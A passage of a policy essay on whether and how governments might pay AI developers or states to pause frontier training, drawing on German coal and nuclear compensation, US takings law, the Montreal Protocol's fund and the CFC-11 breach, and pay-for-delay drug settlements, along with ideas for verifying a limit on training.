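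Over seven rounds of bidding, owners agreed to stop burning coal at more than 40 plants with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Some would probably have stopped anyway. Winners of the first round had only a month to stop, so critics suspected that the round mainly attracted owners who already planned to close. In the third round, at least one owner asked for no compensation, which suggests that it expected little profit from continuing to burn coal. Germany stayed on course for its 2022 target despite the shortage of bids, partly because other plants were closing or switching fuel outside the scheme.

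The auction also favoured the wrong plants. Officials adjusted the ranking of bids for each plant's total carbon emissions, which helped modern plants because they ran more often and so emitted more. About two-thirds of the capacity that won in the first round was modern, while older plants that emitted more per unit of electricity kept running. Paying for AI pauses by the number of chips idled could repeat this mistake, because a thousand chips training an advanced model may be far more dangerous than a thousand training an ordinary one.

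Germany needed some of the plants back after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the government let closed plants return to the market temporarily. By January 2023, the owners of 12 plants had said they would bring them back. Those plants made up 40 percent of the capacity the government had paid to close. A contract for an AI pause should settle in advance how much of the fee a developer returns if the government ends the pause early.

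### Negotiating with two owners

A plant owner can profit from a negotiation when it knows its costs and officials do not. Suppose that closing a plant would cost its owner either €40 million or €100 million. Officials think the two equally likely, and they value the closure at €200 million. If they offer €100 million, the owner accepts in either case, and the public gains €100 million. If they offer €40 million, the owner accepts only half the time, so the expected gain is half of €160 million, or €80 million. Officials should therefore offer €100 million, even though a low-cost owner would receive €60 million more than its costs.

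If the government valued the closure at only €150 million, it would gain €50 million from the high offer and an average of €55 million from the low one, so it should make the low offer and risk a refusal. The more a government wants a closure, the more sense it makes to overpay. In an auction with enough bidders, an owner that exaggerates the compensation it needs may lose to another bidder and later have to close without compensation.

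Germany negotiated the lignite closures partly because two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 percent of the capacity, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). Lignite is also too expensive to transport far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine, and closing a mine must be planned long in advance. The law fixed compensation at €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG.

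RWE's 16 units had a combined capacity of about 8,800 MW, so its payment was roughly €295,000 per MW. According to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023), the hard-coal auctions had cost only about €700 million by February 2023. That is about €67,000 per MW. Lignite plants are cheap to run, so their owners had more profit to lose, and closing early also raised the cost of restoring the mines, so negotiation does not explain the whole difference.

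EU law generally bars governments from subsidising particular companies, so Germany needed the Commission's approval. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2021 and questioned how Germany had calculated the lost profits. German officials had assumed that without the closure law the plants would run for another 48 to 70 years, although most of RWE's had opened in the 1960s and 1970s. The officials had relied on energy forecasts from 2018, before a sharp rise in carbon prices, and had supplied detailed figures for only two units.

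In October 2022 RWE agreed to close three of its newest units in 2030 instead of 2038, while two older ones stayed open 15 months longer than planned. Officials also recalculated its losses using recent market prices, after wholesale electricity prices had risen nearly eightfold in two years. They found that eight units would lose €2.2 billion in profits by the end of 2026, more than the payments' present value of €1.7 billion. DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* reports that the Commission approved the payment in December 2023 after finding that RWE's lost profits exceeded it.

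RWE's payment stayed at €2.6 billion even though the closing dates and the calculation both changed. This suggests that the two sides agreed on a sum and officials then looked for figures to support it. The Commission's review produced better evidence but did not reduce the payment.

LEAG and the German government signed their contract in December 2025, according to Linklaters (2025), which advised on the deal. The contract provides up to €1.75 billion in total (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*). It first covers fixed costs, such as support for workers, and a formula will determine the lost profits when each plant closes. Such a formula would be harder to write for an AI developer. German officials could look up the price at which traders were already buying electricity for future years, but there is no such market for the output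 of a model that nobody has trained.

### Why an auction would work badly for AI

Srivastav and Zaehringer recommend auctions only where enough companies can compete. They suggest that officials attract more bidders by changing the rules on who can take part, but the pauses that smaller AI developers could sell would mostly matter less. One megawatt of coal power is also a fairly good substitute for another, whereas AI developers' projects may differ greatly in danger. The following example uses three invented developers and measures danger in arbitrary units.

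| Developer | Cost of pausing | Danger its pause would remove | Cost per unit of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 10 units | $4 billion |
| B | $15 billion | 2 units | $7.5 billion |
| C | $10 billion | 1 unit | $10 billion |

If the government has $30 billion and accepts the lowest bids, it pays B and C $25 billion in total to pause. That removes only 3 of the 13 units of danger and leaves the most dangerous project running. The most dangerous project is likely to be the most expensive to stop, because the abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it valuable.

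Officials could instead rank bids by the danger removed per dollar, if they could measure that danger. A would then come first, but it could raise its bid from $40 billion to almost $75 billion and still be cheaper than B per unit of danger removed. Only the budget would stop A from asking for more. Three bidders could also collude much more easily than the owners of dozens of power stations.

A developer might prefer to lose the auction. German officials estimated that the lignite closures would raise electricity prices about 3 percent by 2026, which slightly benefits the plants that stay open. An AI developer that kept training could gain far more by winning its paused rivals' customers.

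Srivastav and Zaehringer's idea of a "menu" bid, in which an owner names a price for each of several closing dates, would still be useful. AI developers could name prices for pauses of three, six and 12 months, with one set for pausing alone and another for pausing together with their rivals. They would probably exaggerate, but officials would see from the difference between the two sets how much of the cost a joint agreement could remove.

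With so few bidders, the threat of an unpaid order would have to keep prices down. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion to pause, but sees a 60 percent chance that Congress will otherwise order the same pause without payment. It should accept anything over $4 billion. The threat would lower the price much less if the courts would make the government pay for an order too.

### What Germany owed its nuclear companies

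German courts had considered a similar question after the country decided to give up nuclear power. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament reversed the extension and set closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law.

On 6 December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the nuclear exit. It ruled that the exit was not an expropriation requiring full compensation, because parliament had restricted how the companies used their plants without acquiring the plants for the state. But the court found that parliament had treated the companies unfairly in two ways. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate all the electricity that a 2002 law had allowed them, and companies had invested in their plants during the few months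 when the government was promising to let the plants run longer.

Parliament passed a remedy in 2018, but in 2020 the court ruled that the remedy had never taken effect and that parliament still had to act. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE. In return the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's claim before an international tribunal.

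The court's reasoning protects a company that relied on a government's promises, but not every profit the company hoped to earn. A government that encouraged developers to buy chips, then banned them from training on those chips, might owe some compensation for the wasted investment but none for lost growth.

The lignite companies' claim to a similar right was disputed. RWE told the Commission that forcing its plants to close would violate its property rights unless the state paid enough. Opponents cited a 2018 paper in which the German parliament's research service concluded from the nuclear judgment that the state could in principle close old plants without payment once they had earned back their cost. Thirteen of RWE's 16 units had opened by 1976. RWE also argued that Germany was buying legal certainty, and the contract included a promise not to sue. Germany may therefore have paid part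 of the €2.6 billion to avoid another long court case.

### Whether the US would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment says the US government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. If it seizes property, it generally has to pay. If it only restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges consider three things:

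- how much value the owner lost
- whether the rule upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested
- what kind of action the government took, for example whether it resembled a seizure

*Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports that owners tend to win when courts apply automatic rules, while governments tend to win when courts apply the *Penn Central* balancing test. The automatic rule most relevant here requires compensation when a regulation removes all economic use of a piece of land. The Supreme Court has indicated that a 95 percent loss is not enough to trigger this rule.

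The closest precedent for a temporary halt is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Construction was clouding Lake Tahoe, so a regional agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Owners of vacant lots argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period and that the agency automatically owed them money.

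The court disagreed by six votes to three. It would not treat the 32 months of the ban as a separate piece of property, because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. It also worried that if planners had to pay for every delay, they would rush their work, and owners would hurry to build before the rules changed. The three dissenters thought the ban had lasted almost six years, because they counted a court order that followed it. Chief Justice Rehnquist compared it to a government lease, for which the owners would have received rent.

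A six-month halt on training looks easier to defend than the Tahoe ban, because a developer could keep selling its existing models. Anthropic would lose an estimated $84 billion by pausing alone, about 6 percent of its market value, and would probably lose less if the order also stopped its rivals. A start-up with no model to sell would have a better case for compensation, since it might go bankrupt before the halt ended.

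Developers could argue that they had no reason to expect a pause, because no law limited training when they invested billions. But courts give less protection to such expectations in industries that have long attracted public concern and regulation. Frontier AI is too young to fit that description neatly, though several developers have publicly asked for ways to slow down, and Anthropic warned investors about pauses before they bought its shares.

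The government could also argue that a halt protects national security. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that the US could ban TikTok without compensating its owner, and cites precedents that would help the government make the same case for AI. During the Second World War, the government shut gold mines to free resources for copper mining, and the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. A federal appeals court ruled the same way after the government blocked a nuclear plant over fears about the spread of nuclear weapons, even though private investors had spent over $200 million on it.

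These precedents make it likely, though far from certain, that Congress could order a six-month halt without compensating developers. The government's case would weaken if officials kept renewing the halt, since the Tahoe judges accepted that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. It would weaken much further if the government used the idle chips itself, because the government had to pay when it took over coal mines in the Second World War to deal with strikes. It would therefore probably have to pay developers if it ordered them to hand over their computing for public research.

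### Lawsuits by AI companies

AI companies have already begun to invoke the Takings Clause, though to protect trade secrets rather than to challenge a pause. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a suit that Elon Musk's xAI filed in December 2025 against a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. xAI claimed that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. The company appealed.

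The argument could work better against a law that demanded more detail. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets count as property, and publishing a trade secret destroys it. Inspectors checking a pause would see the kind of information developers want to protect, including how much they train and by what methods. Confidential inspection would reduce both the legal risk and the danger that rivals learn who is ahead.

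Musser suggests that regulators let companies take compensation claims to an arbitrator before going to court. The Supreme Court accepted such a system in the 1984 case, whereas an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that gave companies no way to claim compensation. Congress could likewise order AI developers to stop immediately and let an arbitrator decide later whether the government owed them anything, so that no developer could delay the halt by haggling over the price. The arbitrator would still have to estimate profits that a developer never had the chance to earn.

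### Paying companies that voters want to tax

A government may still choose to pay when the law does not require it. Srivastav and Zaehringer argue that coal companies resist compensation less than they resist a tax. Germany made its payments easier to accept by first appointing a commission with members from across society, and by setting aside money for coal workers and their regions. RWE's power subsidiary employed 8,800 people, most of them in lignite. Anthropic would be a much less sympathetic recipient because its staff have recently become rich.

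The US debate in 2026 was mostly about taking money from AI companies rather than paying them. Senator Sanders justified his plan to take half the stock of large AI companies by arguing that they had built their models from other people's books, songs and computer code, mostly without paying. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called the plan unconstitutional because it would take shares without compensation. The Cato Institute also opposed it, but noted that President Trump had helped set a precedent by having the government acquire stakes in private companies.

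Voters who think AI companies owe them a share of the profits are unlikely to support paying those companies to stop work. As a compromise, the government could pay for a pause and receive new shares in return. The developer would be selling the shares voluntarily, so Somin's objection would not apply. But the company's value might rise when it resumed training, so owning shares would give officials a financial reason to end the pause early.

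Another option uses no public money. Srivastav and Zaehringer discuss a proposal that coal plants that stay open should pay to close others, in proportion to their emissions. Developers that kept training could pay those that paused, in proportion to the computing they used. This would be fairer to taxpayers and would recover some of the profit developers gain when a rival stops. The developers asked to pay might well sue, as energy companies have done over other closures. If every developer paused, none would be left to pay, but a joint pause might need little compensation anyway.

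## Payments to close ozone-damaging factories

German officials could threaten to close power stations without payment if the owners asked for too much. A government can't make that threat to companies in another country, so it needs that country's consent. The closest precedent for buying such consent began in the 1990s, when rich countries paid poorer ones to close factories that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. China closed its CFC plants ahead of schedule, but a few years later illegal CFCs from China were again entering the atmosphere.

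### How the Multilateral Fund paid

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has since ratified, phases out ozone-damaging chemicals. Rich countries had to give up CFCs by the mid-1990s. Developing countries had until 2010 and could get money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Rich countries pay into the Fund but share control of it, because its executive committee has seven members from rich countries and seven from developing ones. In 1999, China and India both sat on the committee and on the smaller group that worked out their own payments.

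The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs a country bears by obeying the treaty. A foam factory that gives up one gas may need new equipment and a more expensive replacement gas. The Fund helps pay for both, but not for the factory's ordinary costs. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) sets out the rates for phasing out HCFCs, the gases that first replaced CFCs and that the treaty later restricted too. For higher running costs, the Fund allowed $1.60 per kilogram of the main foam gas, $3.80 in commercial refrigeration and $6.30 in air conditioning. A foam factory using 100 tonnes a year could claim $160,000, plus help with equipment. Officials needed to know how much gas the factory used, which is easier to check than its lost profits.

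The same rules, adopted in April 2010, denied conversion payments for any production line installed after 21 September 2007, so nobody could build a factory after that date to be paid for converting it. Colombia's coca growers showed why this protection is necessary. It was incomplete, because a country could choose a starting point based on its expected use in 2009 and 2010. A factory built before the cut-off could still have raised that starting point by using more gas in those years.

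For countries that made the chemicals, the Fund agreed a total price for closing the whole industry.

| Agreement | Sum | Payment period | What had to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs (1999) | $150 million | 10 years | All CFC production capacity, in phases |
| India, CFCs (1999) | $82 million | 10 years | All CFC production and, eventually, HCFC production capacity |
| China, HCFCs, first stage (2013) | $95 million | 4 years | Growth in production by 2013, then 10 percent of production by 2015 |

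UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) covers the two CFC deals, in which China's first two instalments came to $21.8 million and India's first to about $13 million. India's grant compensated its producers for keeping production under a ceiling that fell over time, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000). The later HCFC deal required China to dismantle the plants. China also promised that no plant receiving money would switch to making the same gas as an industrial raw material, a use the treaty allows. The Fund deducted from later payments any interest China earned on the money, UNEP (2013) reported. The full HCFC programme could cost up to $385 million, part of it for retiring idle factories, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. Retiring idle factories does not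 cut production immediately, but it stops their owners from restarting them.

The Fund's 2010 model contract for HCFCs shows how it tied payment to results. A country gets its next instalment only if it has met its limit for every year so far, an independent check has usually confirmed this, and the committee has approved its plan for the next period. If the country misses a limit, it loses its right to the scheduled money. The committee may restart payments once the country has caught up, and may deduct a fixed sum for each tonne of the shortfall:

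$$\text{payment} = F - r \times (A - L)$$

Here $F$ is the scheduled instalment, $A$ the amount the country used, $L$ its limit and $r$ the penalty per tonne. If a country due $2 million exceeded its limit by 50 tonnes, at a penalty of $10,000 a tonne, it would lose $500,000. A government paying for an AI pause could copy this rule, counting chips instead of tonnes, to penalise small breaches without ending the whole deal.

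The committee also decided in 1999 that a company that cancelled its project could not reapply for two years, and could then request no more than the original grant. This removed much of the incentive to cancel in order to seek a better offer. An AI developer that abandoned a pause halfway through would have far more bargaining power than a refrigerator factory, so a similar rule might be worth including in its contract.

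Donors also broke promises. By November 1999 they had paid $858 million of the $983 million they had pledged for 1991 to 1998. A country that stopped its AI projects in return for yearly payments could reasonably restart them if the money came late, so the paying governments would do better to deposit several years' money with a third party at the start.

### The return of CFC-11

The payments seem to have worked. China closed its CFC factories nearly three years early, according to the World Bank (2013), which managed many of the projects. The Bank recorded a fall in Chinese foam makers' use of the gas CFC-11 from 12,071 tonnes in 2001 to zero in 2008.

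In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2013, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The most likely explanation was new production in East Asia.

The campaign group EIA, which had also investigated the HFC-23 credits, contacted Chinese foam companies, bought samples and tested them. It accused 18 companies of buying or selling CFC-11, which suppliers had mixed into the chemicals for making foam. EIA attributed the return of the banned gas mostly to price. The main legal foam gas had become expensive because China tightened its building insulation standards in 2012 and began phasing out that gas in 2013, under the same treaty that had banned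 CFC-11.

Rigby and colleagues (2019) combined air measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of how wind carries gas, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Yang puts China's share at more than half. The origin of the remainder is still uncertain, partly because few stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa and South America.

China at first called EIA's report baseless. It then inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and found CFC-11 in products from 10 of them, along with two illegal production sites holding 29.9 tonnes. The emissions that scientists had detected implied illegal production of roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. Production can be much larger than emissions because foam traps most of the gas and releases it slowly. The inspectors found less than a thousandth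 of the lowest estimate. Some producers had probably shut down before the inspectors arrived, because the accusations were already public.

By November 2018, China had admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". A second campaign followed in 2019, and emissions fell sharply, soon enough to avoid substantially delaying the ozone layer's recovery. EIA (2021) agreed that the gas was declining again but said that nobody knew how much had leaked or how much remained in foam.

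The punishments were small. In the first prosecution, the company was fined about $100,000 and forfeited $200,000 of its profits. The treaty's members never formally blamed China, which Yang attributes to China's quick response. The Fund had little to withhold under the CFC agreement, because the ten years of payments had ended before the breach began. China was still receiving money to phase out HCFCs, but under the Fund's model contract, decisions about a country's other projects do not change the agreed sum. Japan did warn that continued illegal production might make it hard to keep supporting the Fund at the same level.

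### Checking without the recipient's help

Officials often inspected China's approximately 50 licensed producers of ozone-damaging chemicals, but the breach happened outside those plants. The illegal producers were small and hidden, and their customers were scattered among thousands of foam businesses. Even perfectly accurate checks at the licensed plants could have missed the entire breach. Inspectors also had no portable equipment for testing foam chemicals, because they did not expect anyone to go back to CFC-11.

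A paid AI pause could fail in the same way. An inspector could confirm that Anthropic's registered data centres had stopped training and still miss training at a contractor's data centre abroad. The government would need some evidence that did not depend on the developer's cooperation or its own list of sites.

Atmospheric measurements provided that evidence for CFCs. Even if a factory's owners falsify its accounts, scientists can detect its gas in air sampled elsewhere. Training a model leaves no comparable trace. Satellite images and power records could reveal an undeclared data centre, but they wouldn't show whether its chips were training a model or serving customers.

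Air measurements were also slow. The *Nature* article appeared about five years after the rise in emissions, and the scientists who found the rise were not working as the treaty's inspectors. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but detecting secret training five years late would be useless because a developer could finish several generations of models in that time.

### What helped the ozone treaty

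The treaty bound all of the competitors, so an Indian company that closed its CFC plant knew that a Chinese rival would have to close too. The Fund therefore had to pay only the cost of closing. No treaty limits AI training, so a payment must also cover the business lost to rivals, which made up most of the estimated $84 billion that Anthropic would need to pause alone for six months. That is about 80 times the total the Fund approved for all developing countries between 1991 and 1999.

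The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and export markets. Members of an AI moratorium could partly replicate this by refusing to sell outsiders the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make. The threat is weaker against China, which makes its own chips and already faces American limits on the ones it can buy. Models are also much easier to smuggle than tonnes of gas.

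Good substitutes for the banned chemicals were available, and chemical companies could make money selling them. Yang argues that the treaty succeeded largely because it served the interests of industry in both rich and poor countries. During an AI pause, existing models could meet many customers' needs, but an army or a company that wants to be ahead of its rival has no substitute for a better model. The CFC-11 breach suggests that the permitted option also has to stay affordable. If governments capped the use of existing models as well as training, the price of AI would rise, and so would the profit from secretly training a new model.

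The last advantage was that officials could measure what they were paying for. They counted tonnes of gas and weighted each type by the damage it does to ozone, using weights that stayed the same from year to year. Computing can be counted too, but the damage a given amount could do is unknown and grows as training methods improve. A limit on computing would need regular tightening to stay equally strict, and each tightening could reopen the argument about compensation.

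Ten years after the 1999 agreements with China and India, members also asked the Fund to revise them so that both countries could make CFCs for medicines. An AI agreement would probably need exceptions too, such as for medical research, and developers would have good reason to call as much of their work medical as they could.

### Paying another state to hold back

Through the Fund, rich countries that had already accepted limits paid poorer ones that had accepted them in principle but needed help. The main candidates for an AI agreement, the US and China, are rivals. It's hard to imagine Congress sending China tens of billions of dollars to slow down, or China accepting the money as proof that it had no military reason to continue. Payments are more plausible for third countries, which might otherwise host data centres for developers trying to escape the limit. These countries would mostly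 lose investment, jobs and tax revenue, which are easier to value than a place in the AI race.

Suppose a group of governments promises such a country $10 billion over five years, with $2 billion due at the end of each year if inspectors find no forbidden training. Let $G$ be what the country would gain by cheating, $R$ the money it has still to receive and $q$ the chance that inspectors catch it in time to stop the remaining payments. If money is its only concern, it complies when

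$$qR \ge G$$

With a 50 percent chance of detection, the threat of losing the money outweighs a gain from cheating of up to $5 billion at the start of the first year. By the start of the fifth year, only $2 billion remains to be paid, so the threat outweighs a gain of only up to $1 billion. If the governments instead pay $1 billion a year and hold back $5 billion until the end, that limit rises to $3 billion. Under either schedule, the threat disappears once the last payment has been made. The last payment under China's CFC agreement had already been made when foam makers returned to CFC-11.

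No realistic payment satisfies this condition if $G$ is the value of being first to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). A state that believes in that prize would comply only if it expected others to detect and stop its project before it finished. Money could still help with ordinary commercial losses.

Besides cash, the paying states could offer a country guaranteed access to the best permitted models, or reserve part of their computing capacity for its hospitals and universities. They could cut off this access on the day of a breach, which they could not do with a cash grant. But the receiving country would worry that they might also cut it off during an unrelated dispute.

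### What the treaty proposals offer

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal appeals to China mainly for strategic reasons. In the scenario, China is well behind by 2029, has less computing power and fears it will never be able to catch up. The deal protects it from an American monopoly, and one of the authors argues that it would put frontier AI in the hands of more companies in more countries.

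*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this would be enough. It puts the current American lead at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident China might not believe it needed one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. The author replies that if China catches up, the US will have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but it means the leading country may always need some further inducement, and that country is the one least likely to be short of money.

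Chip owners might need little compensation under Plan A. They would lose some freedom over how they used their chips but would keep a growing business, because the plan would let computing grow to the equivalent of up to 100 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip that developers used widely in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of that computing would run finished models under government monitoring. Some readers on the forum preferred to limit the supply of chips and let research continue more slowly, which one of them thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Chipmakers and data-centre owners would lose far more under that version, and somebody would have to decide whether to pay them.

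The critique's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Each government could destroy the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. Short of that, they would bargain. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company discovers how to make models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree. One author replied that the group had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better design.

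The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund suggests a way to enforce a pause. It has a committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries, published criteria, independent checks, and a funding deduction for each tonne over the limit. A state that commits a small violation loses a small amount of money, and the agreement survives. Payments between the US and China may be unrealistic, but each could place a large deposit with a neutral body and lose part of it for each violation. They would still have to agree on who decides that a violation has occurred.

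Researchers who want a halt to superintelligence have also drafted treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published one in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using present-day AI, as they could under the ten-year halt proposed in October 2026, with its run-only chips. Both plans mainly offer a reluctant country safety from everyone else's superintelligence, which a government would value highly if it shared the fear but hardly at all otherwise.

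Chip owners would keep the income from serving customers. But today's chips can both run and train models, so under the ten-year plan somebody would have to modify or replace them. That is an incremental cost in the Fund's sense, because invoices could prove it. If a country had a million such chips, replacing them at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion. Paying for this would be easier to justify to voters than paying for lost profits. The old chips could be destroyed under supervision, as China had to dismantle its HCFC lines.

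### Verifying a limit on training

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments could record each chip when it is made, require owners to keep large numbers of them only in registered buildings, and send inspectors to count them. Chips sold before the register began would be the hardest to find.

The inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can answer users on a much smaller group, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips or measure the traffic. Plan A would also place taps on the optical cables so that governments could read what passes through them. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work to check the declared results. Sampling keeps the cost down,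 and the Fund does it too. UNEP's agreement with China on HCFC use requires a check of at least 5 percent of the production lines that factories say they have converted.

Reading all the traffic would also give governments access to people's private conversations with AI. Plan A would exempt the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s worldwide from any record-keeping, and relies on governments to respect the exemption. The author who replied to the critique thinks the plan would still work with much more private use. Measuring only the volume and pattern of traffic would be less intrusive, but a developer could more easily disguise training as ordinary service.

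Several gaps would remain even with good inspectors. One is that a few thousand missing chips matter more as training methods improve. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips for three months, or 300,000 chip-months. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need five years to train it. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, the same model would need 75,000 chip-months after two years, and the hidden site could train it in 15 months.

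The treaty's supporters disagree about how to close this gap. Plan A would slow the discovery of better methods but make research public, so that outsiders could notice dangerous advances. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead restrict publication and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then know any powerful new method, and each could use it secretly. Publishing the method would give it to everyone else too, so neither policy works without a way to find hidden chips.

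If a model learned while serving customers, as in Plan A's 2031 episode, the chips would be training and running it at once, so inspectors could no longer approve one and forbid the other. A treaty would need to ban such models early or limit how much they could change between safety tests.

Insiders may be the best protection against a hidden project, since any of the engineers, electricians and suppliers it needed could report it. China set up a hotline with rewards for reporting illegal CFCs. In an AI agreement, a $50 million reward for the first engineer to expose a secret training run would cost nothing if nobody cheated, and it would make every new recruit a risk to the project's organizers. The engineer would also need a safe country to move to, which other treaty members could promise in advance.

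## Payments between drug companies to delay competition

The Multilateral Fund paid factory owners to give up a business they would rather have kept. By contrast, some drug companies have paid rivals to delay competing with them, which made both sides richer at the expense of patients and insurers. AI developers could also profit from a delay if it held back all their rivals, so a government that paid them to pause might be rewarding them for something they already wanted.

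### How both drug companies gain

A drug's patent keeps other companies from selling the drug until the patent expires. Since 1984, US law has encouraged makers of generics, which are cheaper copies, to challenge weak patents early. The patent holder usually sues, and the two companies often settle. In a "pay for delay" settlement, the patent holder pays the challenger to drop the challenge and stay off the market until an agreed date.

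Suppose a brand-name drug earns its maker $1 billion a year in profit. If a generic enters the market, prices fall, and the brand earns $300 million while the generic earns $200 million.

| | Generic enters now | Brand pays $400 million for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Brand's profit | $300 million | $600 million |
| Generic's profit | $200 million | $400 million |
| Extra cost to patients and insurers | None | $500 million |

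The brand-name company would pay up to $700 million to avoid competition, and the generic company would accept anything over $200 million, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both. If people buy the same amount of the drug either way, the companies' combined gain of $500 million comes entirely from patients and insurers.

A settlement can be harmless if the patent is sound, because the generic company had no right to enter the market. Suppose the patent has 10 years left and a court is equally likely to uphold it or strike it down. A settlement without payment might reflect those odds by letting the generic company enter after five years. If the brand-name company adds a large payment, the generic company might agree to wait nine. The patent is no stronger than before, so the extra four years of delay come from the payment.

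The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, estimated in a 2010 staff study that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. On average, settlements with a payment kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer than settlements without one. That comparison is rough, because a settlement over a drug with many years left on its patent may include both a payment and a late entry date for the generic.

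### What the Supreme Court decided

The leading case, *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. In 2006 Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before Solvay's patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and to pay two other companies smaller sums. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, but the FTC argued that the services were worth little.

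Lower courts had dismissed the case because the delay did not outlast the patent. The Supreme Court revived it by five votes to three. The FTC wanted every such payment to be presumed illegal, but the Court declined and told lower courts to weigh each deal's effects on competition. A payment might reflect the legal costs the patent holder saved, or a fair price for real services. But a large payment with no such explanation suggests the patent holder doubts its patent would survive a trial and is sharing its monopoly profits to avoid one. The dissenters thought a company acting within the limits of its patent should be safe from antitrust law.

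The FTC counted 40 potential pay-for-delay deals in the 2012 fiscal year and 14 in 2015, while the total number of patent settlements rose from 140 to 170, which shows that companies could settle without paying for delay. In 2015 Teva agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle the FTC's claim that Cephalon, a company it had bought, paid four generic makers more than $300 million to wait until 2012 to sell their versions of a drug.

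Some payments may have taken less visible forms. Settlements over the cancer drug Revlimid let generic makers sell limited quantities from 2022 and unlimited quantities only from 2026. Critics argue that such limits work like a payment, because a generic maker with a small quota has little reason to cut its price.

### When AI developers would welcome a delay

Developers don't need to be paid for a joint pause that saves them money. If the government paid them anyway, the public would fund the fee through taxes and also face slower improvement or higher prices. Patients get nothing in return for a delayed generic, whereas an AI pause might reduce a serious danger. The pause could therefore be worthwhile even if developers profited from it, but that would be a reason to agree to the pause without paying a fee.

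Some evidence suggests that delay could support developers' prices. In *OPEC for Tokens?*, the commentator divergentcompute compares government reviews of new models to OPEC's production quotas, because both slow the arrival of new supply. The price of running a model of a given ability had been falling about fiftyfold a year, according to the piece, but fell by only about 6 percent in the first part of 2026. Divergentcompute acknowledges that hardware costs and changing demand could also explain the slowdown. The reviews began only in June, so they can't explain the slowdown in the months before.

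Developers would not necessarily profit from a joint pause. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, and customers might spend less if no new ones were released. Anthropic's prospectus led thezvi to infer that the company is unwilling to slow down alone. That position doesn't establish its motive, since a company could hold it to protect its profits or because it sincerely believed a solo pause would achieve nothing.

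Officials could ask what a payment to a developer is for, as judges now do with payments in drug settlements. A developer that asks for much more than its documented costs to join a pause should have to justify the excess.

They should also look for money moving between developers. Anthropic already rents computing from its competitors SpaceXAI and Google. Nothing suggests that these contracts are more than purchases of scarce computing. But if one developer agreed to pause while a rival kept training, the rival could reward it by renting it computing at a low price or overpaying it for a service. One idea borrowed from the coal debate is to have active developers pay the paused ones, which would look very much like pay for delay if the companies arranged it themselves.

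### Whether a pause protects the leaders

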